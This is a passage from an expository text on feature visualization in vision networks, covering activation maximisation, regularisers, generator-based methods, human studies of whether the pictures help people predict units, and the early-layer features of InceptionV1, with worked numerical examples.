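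Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights (3, 4), and the input must have length 1. At the starting input (1, 0), the response is 3. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so adding a tenth of it gives (1.3, 0.4), which rescales to about (0.96, 0.29) and raises the response to about 4.0. Further steps approach (0.6, 0.8), where the response reaches its maximum of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This input is (3, 4) divided by 5, so the picture is just the filter scaled to length 1. The method therefore shows nothing new for a first-layer unit, but it is useful because the same procedure works for units at any depth.

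Erhan and colleagues tried this method on three-layer networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12×12-pixel patches of natural scenes. They ran each search from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest response. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same picture, and each picture mostly activated its own unit and not the others. Some units in the second and third layers seemed to detect corners. With 20×20 patches, which are still far smaller than photographs, different starts no longer led to a single best picture.

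Searching a collection of photographs for strong responses is simpler than generating an image, but it cannot separate things that always occur together. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The photograph does not show whether the grass contributes to the response. If an image generated from noise to excite the unit contains grass as well as a mower, the grass probably raised the response.

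Simonyan and colleagues were the first to apply the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They maximised the score $S_c$ for a class *c*, with a penalty on the image *I* in place of the fixed length:

$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\|I\|_2^2$$

For the linear unit above, the solution is the filter divided by 2λ, which is again (0.6, 0.8) if λ is 2.5. A penalty like this, which steers the search towards certain images, is called a regulariser.

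The same search can target different parts of a network. In the notation used earlier for a layer, where $y_k(i,j)$ is the value of channel *k* at one position, the main versions are:

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| A unit at one position | $y_k(i,j)$ |
| A whole unit, or channel | the sum of $y_k(i,j)$ over all positions |
| A layer | the sum of $y_k(i,j)^2$ over all channels and positions |
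| A class score | $S_c$ |
| A class probability | $e^{S_c}/\sum_{c'}e^{S_{c'}}$ |

The channel version rewards a response everywhere, so it tends to fill the image with copies of the feature. For a class, one can maximise either its probability or its score, but the probability can rise while the score stays the same. If there are only two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the other class's score to −2 raises the first to 98%, though the image contains no more evidence for it. Simonyan and colleagues got poor pictures from probabilities and used scores instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got poor pictures from probabilities, but they add that another reason may be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

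The layer version became famous as DeepDream. In *Inceptionism* (June 2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from ordinary photographs and strengthened whatever features a chosen layer already detected in them. This creates a feedback loop. A cloud that slightly activates bird features becomes more like a bird, which activates those features more strongly at the next step, until a detailed bird appears. Early layers produced strokes and ornamental patterns, and later ones animals and buildings. The three engineers released the code two weeks later in *DeepDream* (2015), and Olah and Satyanarayan recall in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) that DeepDream grew into a small art movement.

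DeepDream gives a rough impression of how complex a layer's features are. It reveals little about single units, because the layer objective mixes all of them and the starting photograph influences what appears. Mordvintsev and colleagues also made pictures of single classes from noise, which were more useful as evidence. The pictures for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, because the score for dumbbells had come to depend partly on arms, perhaps because the training images never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

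### Why plain gradient ascent gives noise

On a deep network trained on photographs, unconstrained gradient ascent produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to very strongly. This happens partly because an image has a huge number of pixels and the network has learned from only a tiny fraction of possible images. Many changes, each too faint to notice, can add up to a large response. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

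They think strides and pooling are also an important cause, although they do not fully understand the effect. A filter three pixels wide that moves with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 contribute to two outputs and pixel 4 to only one, so the gradient tends to alternate between strong and weak from one pixel to the next. Max pooling has a similar effect because it passes the gradient back to only one position in each block. Gradient ascent adds these uneven steps to the image thousands of times.

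One remedy is to penalise fine detail. The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 0 1 0 1 has three such differences and a row of 0 0 1 1 has one, so the second row has a lower penalty. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, since 0 0 1 1 still has a higher penalty than a uniform row. A bilateral filter reduces this problem because it smooths an image but preserves strong edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers that together gave clearer pictures.

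Another remedy is random jitter, which shifts the image by a few pixels before each step. Shifting a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so the pattern may now inhibit a unit it excited before. A dog's ear looks almost the same after the shift. Over many steps, the fine patterns tend to cancel while larger shapes build up. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

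Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also made the search adjust waves instead of pixels. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of these waves, from coarse to fine. Coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so the researchers scaled the waves to give every frequency equal energy. A step of a given size then changes the coarse waves more.

Two neighbouring pixels show the effect. If the gradient is 3 for the left pixel and −1 for the right, a plain step brightens the left pixel and darkens the right, which adds fine detail. The pixels can instead be described by a shared brightness *s* and a difference *d*, so that the left pixel is 3*s* + *d* and the right pixel is 3*s* − *d*. The gradient is then 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 for *s* and 3 + 1 = 4 for *d*. Adding these to *s* and *d* changes the left pixel by 18 + 4 = 22 and the right by 18 − 4 = 14. Both become brighter, and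 the added contrast between them is small by comparison.

Colours need similar treatment because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and adjusted three uncorrelated combinations of the colours rather than the red, green and blue values themselves.

Unlike a penalty, these changes of coordinates do not alter which images are optimal, but they change the route the search takes and may lead it to a different local optimum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their method mainly speeds up the search or also selects more natural images. The pictures kept improving with more steps, which suggests that the search had not finished, but the new coordinates reduced fine patterns even without any other regulariser.

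### Learned generators

Nguyen and colleagues used a much stronger constraint. They took a generator, a second network trained to turn a short code into a realistic image, and searched for the best code instead of the best pixels:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\; h(G(y))-\lambda\|y\|$$

Here *G*(*y*) is the image the generator makes from code *y*, and λ was 0.005. They also kept each number in the code within its typical range for real photographs. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from responses in the sixth layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The pictures had natural colours and coherent objects, and looked more realistic than any earlier ones.

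It is hard to tell how much of that realism comes from the unit and how much from the generator. A generator that has learned to draw photographs tends to draw complete objects, even for a unit that responds only to part of one. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the overall structure does not come from the generator, and the method also worked on a network trained on Places instead of ImageNet. But the pictures became worse as the network became less like CaffeNet, with ResNet worse than InceptionV1, and the method drew human and animal faces poorly. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their settings for image quality, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. A clear picture is therefore not evidence that the search has found what the unit responds to most.

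Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all these methods on a scale from optimisation without constraints, which gives noise, to photographs from the dataset, which are realistic but contain misleading correlations. Methods with stronger constraints are closer to the photographs and share more of their problems.

### Units with more than one picture

Even a perfect search can mislead if a unit responds to several things. Consider a unit whose response is the larger of two linear filters, (3, 4) and (−4, 0):

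$$h(x)=\max(3x_1+4x_2,\;-4x_1)$$

Among inputs of length 1, the highest response is again 5, at (0.6, 0.8). There is a second peak at (−1, 0), where the response is 4 and every small change lowers it. A search from one random start finds one of the two peaks. Erhan and colleagues ran many searches and kept only the strongest result, which here would always discard the second peak. The resulting picture would be accurate but would describe the unit incompletely.

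Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimise several images together and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them. In this example, one could optimise two images and subtract their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and negative for directions more than a right angle apart. Two copies of the stronger peak score 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Images at the two different peaks have a cosine similarity of −0.6 and score 5 + 4 + 0.6 = 9.6, so the second peak now appears.

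For real images the term compares textures and not pixels. For each image *a*, it uses a table $G_a$ whose entries are the products of the responses of each pair of channels in a layer, summed over all positions:

$$C_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

where vec writes a table out as one long list of numbers. Because the sums ignore position, moving the same object to another part of the image hardly counts as a difference.

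The simple picture for one unit in mixed4a of InceptionV1 showed two eyes below downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the common element was fur. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were much like dog fur. A unit in mixed5a responded to many kinds of ball, and one in mixed4e to both cats and cars.

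The diversity term has its own side effects. In the two-filter example, the combined score can rise above 9.6 if both images move slightly away from their peaks and become less alike. In real pictures, the term can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and may divide a feature in unnatural ways.

### Methods for deeper networks

The 2017 method worked well on InceptionV1 and VGG but not on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to fine patterns that the method's scaling no longer suppressed. They used a vision transformer to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more high-frequency energy in them than in real photographs, which they did not see with VGG.

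Their method, MACO, makes the frequency content a fixed condition. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases φ:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[h\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here *r* holds the average magnitudes, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, and τ is a random crop with added noise. Edges appear where many waves line up, so phase carries most of the information that people use to recognise objects.

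Fel and colleagues gave pictures of ResNet classes to six other classifiers, which assigned the intended label to 82–97% of MACO's pictures and 20–64% of those from the 2017 method. However, when they removed the crops and noise from MACO for another vision transformer, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, though the pictures became less like photographs. They also acknowledge that if a unit responds to something unusual in photographs, an accurate picture may need an unnatural spectrum, which MACO rules out.

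Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object to maximisation because a response rises with repeated copies of a feature and with anything that often accompanies it. Their method instead makes the picture's responses inside the network resemble those to reference images, either photographs of a class or the patches that activate a unit most. Within each channel, it sorts both sets of values and matches the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. If the picture gives 5, 1 and 3 at three positions and the reference gives 2, 0 and 4, the targets become 4, 0 and 2. The positions can differ, but a picture with twenty strong responses does not match a reference with two. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each response by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird's beak has less influence.

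ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures, 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of those made with the 2017 method. CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's. Fel and colleagues reported high scores for MACO, but they used a different version of ResNet and a different image size. Such scores evidently depend a good deal on the details of the test, and none of them measures whether a picture helps a person predict what a unit will do.

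VITAL also loses some of the independence from photographs that made optimisation attractive. Its pictures imitate photographs that already activate the unit, so a match between them is weaker evidence of what the unit responds to than it would be for a picture made from noise. The relevance weights are supposed to remove accidental features, so their accuracy limits the quality of the pictures.

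*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) argues that an explanation of a feature should describe how the feature changes the distribution of natural images, rather than present a single best image. Activation maximisation picks an extreme point that may be unlike any typical image, and its regularisers add artefacts of their own. A dataset search that keeps every photograph with a response above some threshold will return mostly photographs just above it, because strong responses are rare, so a small change in the threshold can change many of the examples.

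They propose to choose the distribution *q* that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images *p* while reaching a given average response. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The solution is

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where *s*(*x*) is the feature's response, β sets how strongly it counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that 90% of photographs give a response of 0, 9% a response of 1 and 1% a response of 2. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the last two groups, and nine in ten of the surviving photographs have the weaker response. With $e^\beta=10$, the weights become 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, so the strongest group makes up 36% of the new distribution. The average response is about the same in both cases, at 1.1 and 1.04, although the new distribution also includes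 photographs with no response at all.

In a two-dimensional simulation, Zhou and colleagues matched the average response of the two approaches and found that theirs stayed closer to the original distribution at all three levels. At the lowest level, the share of samples just above the threshold was almost equal (1.01% against 1.03%), and at the highest, the share with their approach was less than half that of the other (0.83% against 1.86%). To produce images, they steer a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with the response of a feature from a sparse autoencoder or a similar network. The formula specifies exactly how to combine the generator and the feature, which Nguyen and colleagues had left unspecified. But in practice *p* is whatever the diffusion model has learned about photographs, so a detail in the picture may come from the generator rather than the feature.

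## Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

The main argument for optimised pictures, which *Feature Visualization* also makes, is that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what usually appears with that cause, such as the grass around a lawn mower. If this is right, people who have studied a unit's optimised picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph, and how its response will change when part of the photograph is covered. Researchers in Tübingen began testing both predictions in 2020 and found that photographs from the dataset helped people at least as much as the optimised pictures did.

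### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, followed by two new photographs. One photograph activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. People had to pick the one that activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the 2017 method, or natural photographs from ImageNet. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

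| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Without any reference images, people scored close to chance, so the synthetic images contain useful information about a unit. People were more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Participants with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Accuracy was slightly higher for units picked for their clear pictures than for random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

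One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that explanations are meant to predict how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether synthetic images would help more with unusual inputs, such as a lawn mower indoors, where the coincidences in the dataset no longer hold.

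People can also score above chance at this task without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but replaced the strongest reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range. Only the weakest photographs still offered a clue. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the ResNet and 53.6% for the transformer, probably because people ruled out the photograph that looked more like the weak examples. The published accuracies therefore overstate how well people understand a unit. Ruling out photographs in this way does not explain why photographs did better than synthetic images, because they also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed only the strongest images.

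The test pairs were also as easy as possible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tried less extreme pairs with two versions of ResNet-50. They took the strong photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, so it still produced a stronger response than 99 in 100 photographs. Accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and came close to chance with synthetic ones. The comparison would be unfair if the unit responded to something different at this lower level. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because the units' responses tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. But a mixture of several features could still produce a smooth distribution.

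### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's response most in one copy, and where it left the response highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

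The study recruited 323 people online, and 50 people completed the task with each of five kinds of reference:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and the differences between them were not significant. Two simple rules that ignore the unit came close to these results. Choosing the copy in which the main object is visible gives 63%, and so does choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. Two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort does not explain the low accuracy.

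This is the best evidence against the claim that synthetic images are better at revealing causes, but the experiment cannot rule out that they help with finer distinctions. A large square can separate a lawn mower from the grass around it, but often cannot separate a dog's eye from the rest of its face.

Both of these experiments used the 2017 method, and newer methods give clearer pictures. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge pictures made with VITAL and with older methods. People rated VITAL's pictures as closer to the class name and, for units inside the network, closer to the photographs that activate the unit. They also described VITAL's class pictures more accurately in their own words. This shows that people can recognise what the pictures depict, which is easier than predicting a unit's response. The ratings for inner units are even weaker evidence, because VITAL is designed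 to imitate the photographs that activate them.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination: clicking on the part of a new photograph where a feature responds, and describing the feature in words. Their 377 participants saw an optimised picture, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the results do not show how much the optimised picture contributed.

### Larger networks and automatic scores

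A larger network might have units that are easier to understand. It has room to give each feature its own unit, which would reduce the need for superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this with the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1 to a ConvNeXt with 89 million weights. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each of 767 units.

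With photographs as reference images, people's accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks beat InceptionV1. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every network tested with both. The vision transformers were tested only with photographs. Synthetic images helped more in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than in an ordinary one, but photographs were still much better.

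Testing every unit of InceptionV1 in this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strong and weak test photographs, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the strong and weak reference images, and *s*(*q*, *E*) the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

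$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to human answers. Suppose that the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the weak photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. The sum in the brackets is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.4. With α = 5, *p* is about 0.88. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs.

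The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. In a new experiment with 236 people, the units picked as easy were easier than random ones, and the units picked as hard were harder.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the reference images. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. When they trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet, its score peaked after the first pass and then declined. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder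 to interpret.

The ranking of networks is less certain than the scores for units. The formula also raises a unit's score when the weak photograph resembles the weak references, so a unit can score well by elimination. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, the benefit of elimination differed by about six percentage points between two networks. Subtracting this benefit reversed their order, and a difference of that size could reorder many of the 835 networks.

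### Early and late layers

A layer's depth usually makes little difference to how well people predict its units. Borowski and colleagues found fairly high accuracy in most layers of InceptionV1, and an advantage for photographs in almost all layers. In the study of nine networks, a layer's position was a poor guide to accuracy except in two networks trained on images with captions, where later layers were clearly easier to understand. On average, the automatic scores start high, fall over the first fifth of a network, rise steadily after that and drop again in the last tenth.

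All but the first of these results come from photographs, so they provide little evidence about whether synthetic images work better at one depth than at another. Photographs can also be less informative in early layers, where a unit may respond to only a tiny part of the image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes early features that often respond in only a few patches, sometimes just one, which makes the whole photograph uninformative. The paper therefore shows only the patches that activated the feature.

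### Does the network process the pictures like photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the pictures without human participants. They used the output units of InceptionV1 because each has a known class. If the picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

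For each layer, they measured the correlation between the responses to three kinds of image pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and the optimised picture of its class. They then rescaled the results so that same-class photographs score 1 and different-class photographs score 0. For example, if the three correlations were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35, the optimised picture would score (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

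The score was close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers, where a cat picture resembled photographs of cats about as little as it resembled photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Some mismatch is to be expected, because a picture that isolates the cause of a response should leave out the sofas and gardens that appear in photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but argue that the layers that detect complex patterns and parts of objects should respond alike to both. The test also covers only pictures of output units. A low score in the early layers means that a picture of the cat unit activates early units differently from a photograph of a cat, but pictures of the early units could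 still be accurate.

Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its pictures mislead, with little or no change in how it processes photographs. The pictures are therefore unreliable for auditing a network that someone else trained.

### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well someone could predict a unit's responses from perfect pictures. Suppose a person knows which inputs produce the unit's highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. If they guess the midpoint for any other input, they will be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two pictures that responds very differently to other inputs. They also proved that no method can guarantee a correct prediction of whether a response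 will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Even a weighted sum of two pixels can defeat the method. Let each pixel range from 0 to 1, and compare

$$f(x)=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad g(x)=0.1x_1+0.9x_2$$

Both *f* and *g* have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their pictures are identical, but at (1, 0) *f* gives 0.9 and *g* gives 0.1. Among the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues list, knowing the minimum and maximum guarantees an exact prediction only for constants and straight-line functions of a single input.

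The example depends on the limit placed on the inputs. With the fixed length that Erhan and colleagues used, the two pictures would be scaled copies of the weights, so they would differ. Fixing the length doesn't help with later units, which are not weighted sums of pixels.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers the worst case, but people's accuracy of 72–82% with synthetic images suggests that trained units are often more regular than that. The same reasoning applies to photographs, since no finite set of examples can determine a function if nothing else is known about it.

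### Pictures as labels

The Circuits researchers use the pictures more modestly, as labels in place of unit numbers in their diagrams of InceptionV1, much as programmers use variable names to refer to values. A picture is easier to remember than "unit 379", but they do not claim that it captures everything the unit does. To decide what a unit detects, they check the picture against other evidence, including dataset examples and weights.

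This agrees with the advice of Geirhos and colleagues, who recommend using the pictures to explore but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other methods. It is also more modest than the original claim. The experiments support the idea that pictures give people some information about a unit's strongest responses, but not the idea that they identify causes better than photographs do.

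A misleading label can still do harm, as a badly named variable can in a program, and adding photographs may not correct it. In the occlusion experiment, people who saw both photographs and synthetic images did no better than people who saw only one kind. None of these experiments showed people a unit's weights.

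## The first five layers of InceptionV1

Interpreting a unit's weights requires knowing what the earlier units detect, so the Circuits researchers worked upwards through InceptionV1 from the first layer. In 2020 they published a catalogue of the 1,056 units in the first five layers. It sorts the units into groups and shows how some of them combine outputs from the previous layer.

### Three claims about networks

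The project rests on three claims, which Olah and colleagues set out in *Zoom In* and described as speculative:

1. Features are the basic elements of a neural network. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted sum of units, though often a single unit is enough.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these circuits too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

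Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim could be worth stating even if it later proved wrong.

The claim about circuits is the easiest to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that features recur across networks.

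The claim about features leaves open which directions to study. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat the choice of a unit, a direction or a circuit as a hypothesis, not a starting assumption. How interpretable a layer looks depends on the axes chosen to describe it. For example, two units with responses *a* and *b* carry the same information as the pair *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and either pair might be easier to interpret. According to *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), most later work on vision circuits has nevertheless kept to units, channels and features, whereas research on language models has concentrated on finding the connections that matter.

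### From edges to boundaries

The table lists the five layers. The unit counts come from the design by Szegedy and colleagues, and the receptive fields are calculated from its filter sizes and strides, using the widest filter in each layer.

| Layer | Units | Receptive field | Features that first appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 pixels | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 pixels | Complex Gabor detectors |
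| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 pixels | Lines, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 pixels | Larger curves, small circles, triangles, black-and-white |
| mixed3b | 480 | 91 pixels | Object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, small heads |

About 85% of the units in conv2d0 are edge or colour-contrast filters, according to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, which the next layer uses.

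Units in conv2d1 have 1×1 filters, so each one reads all 64 channels of conv2d0 at a single position. They cannot arrange edges into shapes, but they can add edge filters together. Consider the filters (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), each followed by a ReLU, and a later unit that sums the two outputs:

| Patch | (−1, +1) after ReLU | (+1, −1) after ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 (bright on the right) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
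| 1 0 (bright on the left) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 (uniform) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum detects an edge whichever side is bright. Without the ReLUs, the two outputs would cancel for every patch.

Each complex Gabor detector in conv2d1 receives excitation from several Gabor filters at similar angles, including pairs with opposite signs. Its response therefore depends much less on the exact position of an edge, or on which side is bright, than that of a simple Gabor filter. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a similar scheme for complex cells, but in InceptionV1 researchers can read the connections directly.

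The 3×3 filters of conv2d2 can detect different edges at different positions. About a quarter of its units detect lines, and respond more strongly to one longer line than to the stripes of a Gabor filter. Others detect tiny curves, corners, textures or lines that spread out from a point, and one unit detects a very small circle. These units are not very selective. For instance, a line unit still responds moderately to a small curve that runs along part of the line.

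The circle and spreading-line units use the same kind of input, so they show how much its arrangement matters. In a simplified version, a unit takes input from one horizontal and one vertical edge detector at each of four positions around a centre. A small ring produces horizontal edges above and below the centre and vertical edges to the left and right. Four lines radiating from the centre produce the opposite arrangement. If a circle unit weights the ring's four edges +1 and the other four −1, the ring scores 4 and the radiating lines score −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. Reversing the signs makes a detector for the radiating lines. If a unit weighted every edge +1, both patterns would score 4 and its output would not distinguish them.

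In mixed3a, a small-circle unit combines early curve detectors with the primitive circle detector from conv2d2, and some eye detectors form in much the same way. Triangle detectors combine lines with shifted lines. Although triangles activate these units, later layers seem to use them mostly to detect several edges at once, or together with many other units to find convex boundaries.

The black-and-white units of mixed3a do something different. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from units that detect colours. A simplified version with three colour inputs is

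$$y=\max(0,\;1-c_1-c_2-c_3)$$

where the 1 is the unit's constant term. A grey patch activates none of the colour units, so the output is 1. A patch that activates one of them at 0.7 gives 0.3, and a patch that activates two at 0.7 and 0.6 gives 0. The unit roughly computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3). Its inputs detect colours, but the unit detects their absence, so the usual description of later features as arrangements of earlier ones does not fit it. Such a unit can help to recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet classes than in others.

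The weights of boundary detectors in mixed3b show that they combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, although they at first look like edge or curve detectors. These signs include changes of colour and the output of high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. The direction of the change hardly matters, so the same boundary detector can respond to fine texture on either side. Like the complex Gabor units, boundary detectors are more tolerant of some changes but still selective for angle.

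Other units in mixed3b combine curves into circles, spirals and S-shapes. Units the researchers call evolute detectors respond to curves that face away from the middle. A group of units detects fur that parts like hair on a head, by combining fur detectors from mixed3a so that the strands converge in a particular way. This feature probably developed in large part because ImageNet includes many dog breeds. The layer also has crude detectors for very small heads and simple detectors for colour.

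The researchers consider boundary detection a goal of early vision, because training creates a feature only if later layers can use it. This is a sensible guide to what to look for, but strong weights into a boundary unit don't show how much the network's final labels depend on it.

### Families of transformed copies

Many of the 1,056 units are altered copies of one another, which makes it possible to understand them in groups. Olah and colleagues describe this as a form of equivariance. In general, a function *f* is equivariant if

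$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

where *g* is a transformation such as a rotation. On the left, *g* rotates the image. On the right, it reorders the units. Suppose that four units detect the same curve at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and an image gives responses of 5, 1, 0 and 1. After a 90° rotation of the image, the responses become 1, 5, 1 and 0, so the numbers are the same but each has moved to the next unit.

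Several kinds of family appear in InceptionV1:

- Rotated copies are very common in the early layers. The number of distinct angles depends on the feature: a line looks the same after half a turn and a cross-hatched texture after a quarter turn, whereas a curve needs the full circle.
- Scaled copies usually lie in different layers. Small circle detectors come early and large ones later.
- Recoloured copies detect the same pattern in other hues, and persist up to the seventh or eighth layer.
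- Mirrored copies, such as dog snouts that face left or right, become common in the middle layers as rotated copies become rarer. Dogs in photographs face both ways but are seldom upside down, which may explain the change.

The weights between families follow the same symmetry. For example, a colour-contrast unit might detect green on its left and purple on its right, and its family contains the same detector at other angles. A centre-surround unit in a later layer detects a green spot on a purple background at any angle. The network can build it from four contrast units by placing each one's positive weights at a different position around the centre, so that its green side always faces inwards. As the contrast unit rotates, the position of its positive weights rotates too.

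A green spot activates all four contrast units, for a sum of 4. A straight border between green and purple activates only one, for a sum of 1. If the centre-surround unit subtracts 2 before its ReLU, it outputs 2 for the spot and 0 for the border. Rotating the image changes which contrast unit detects which part of the edge, but not the sum.

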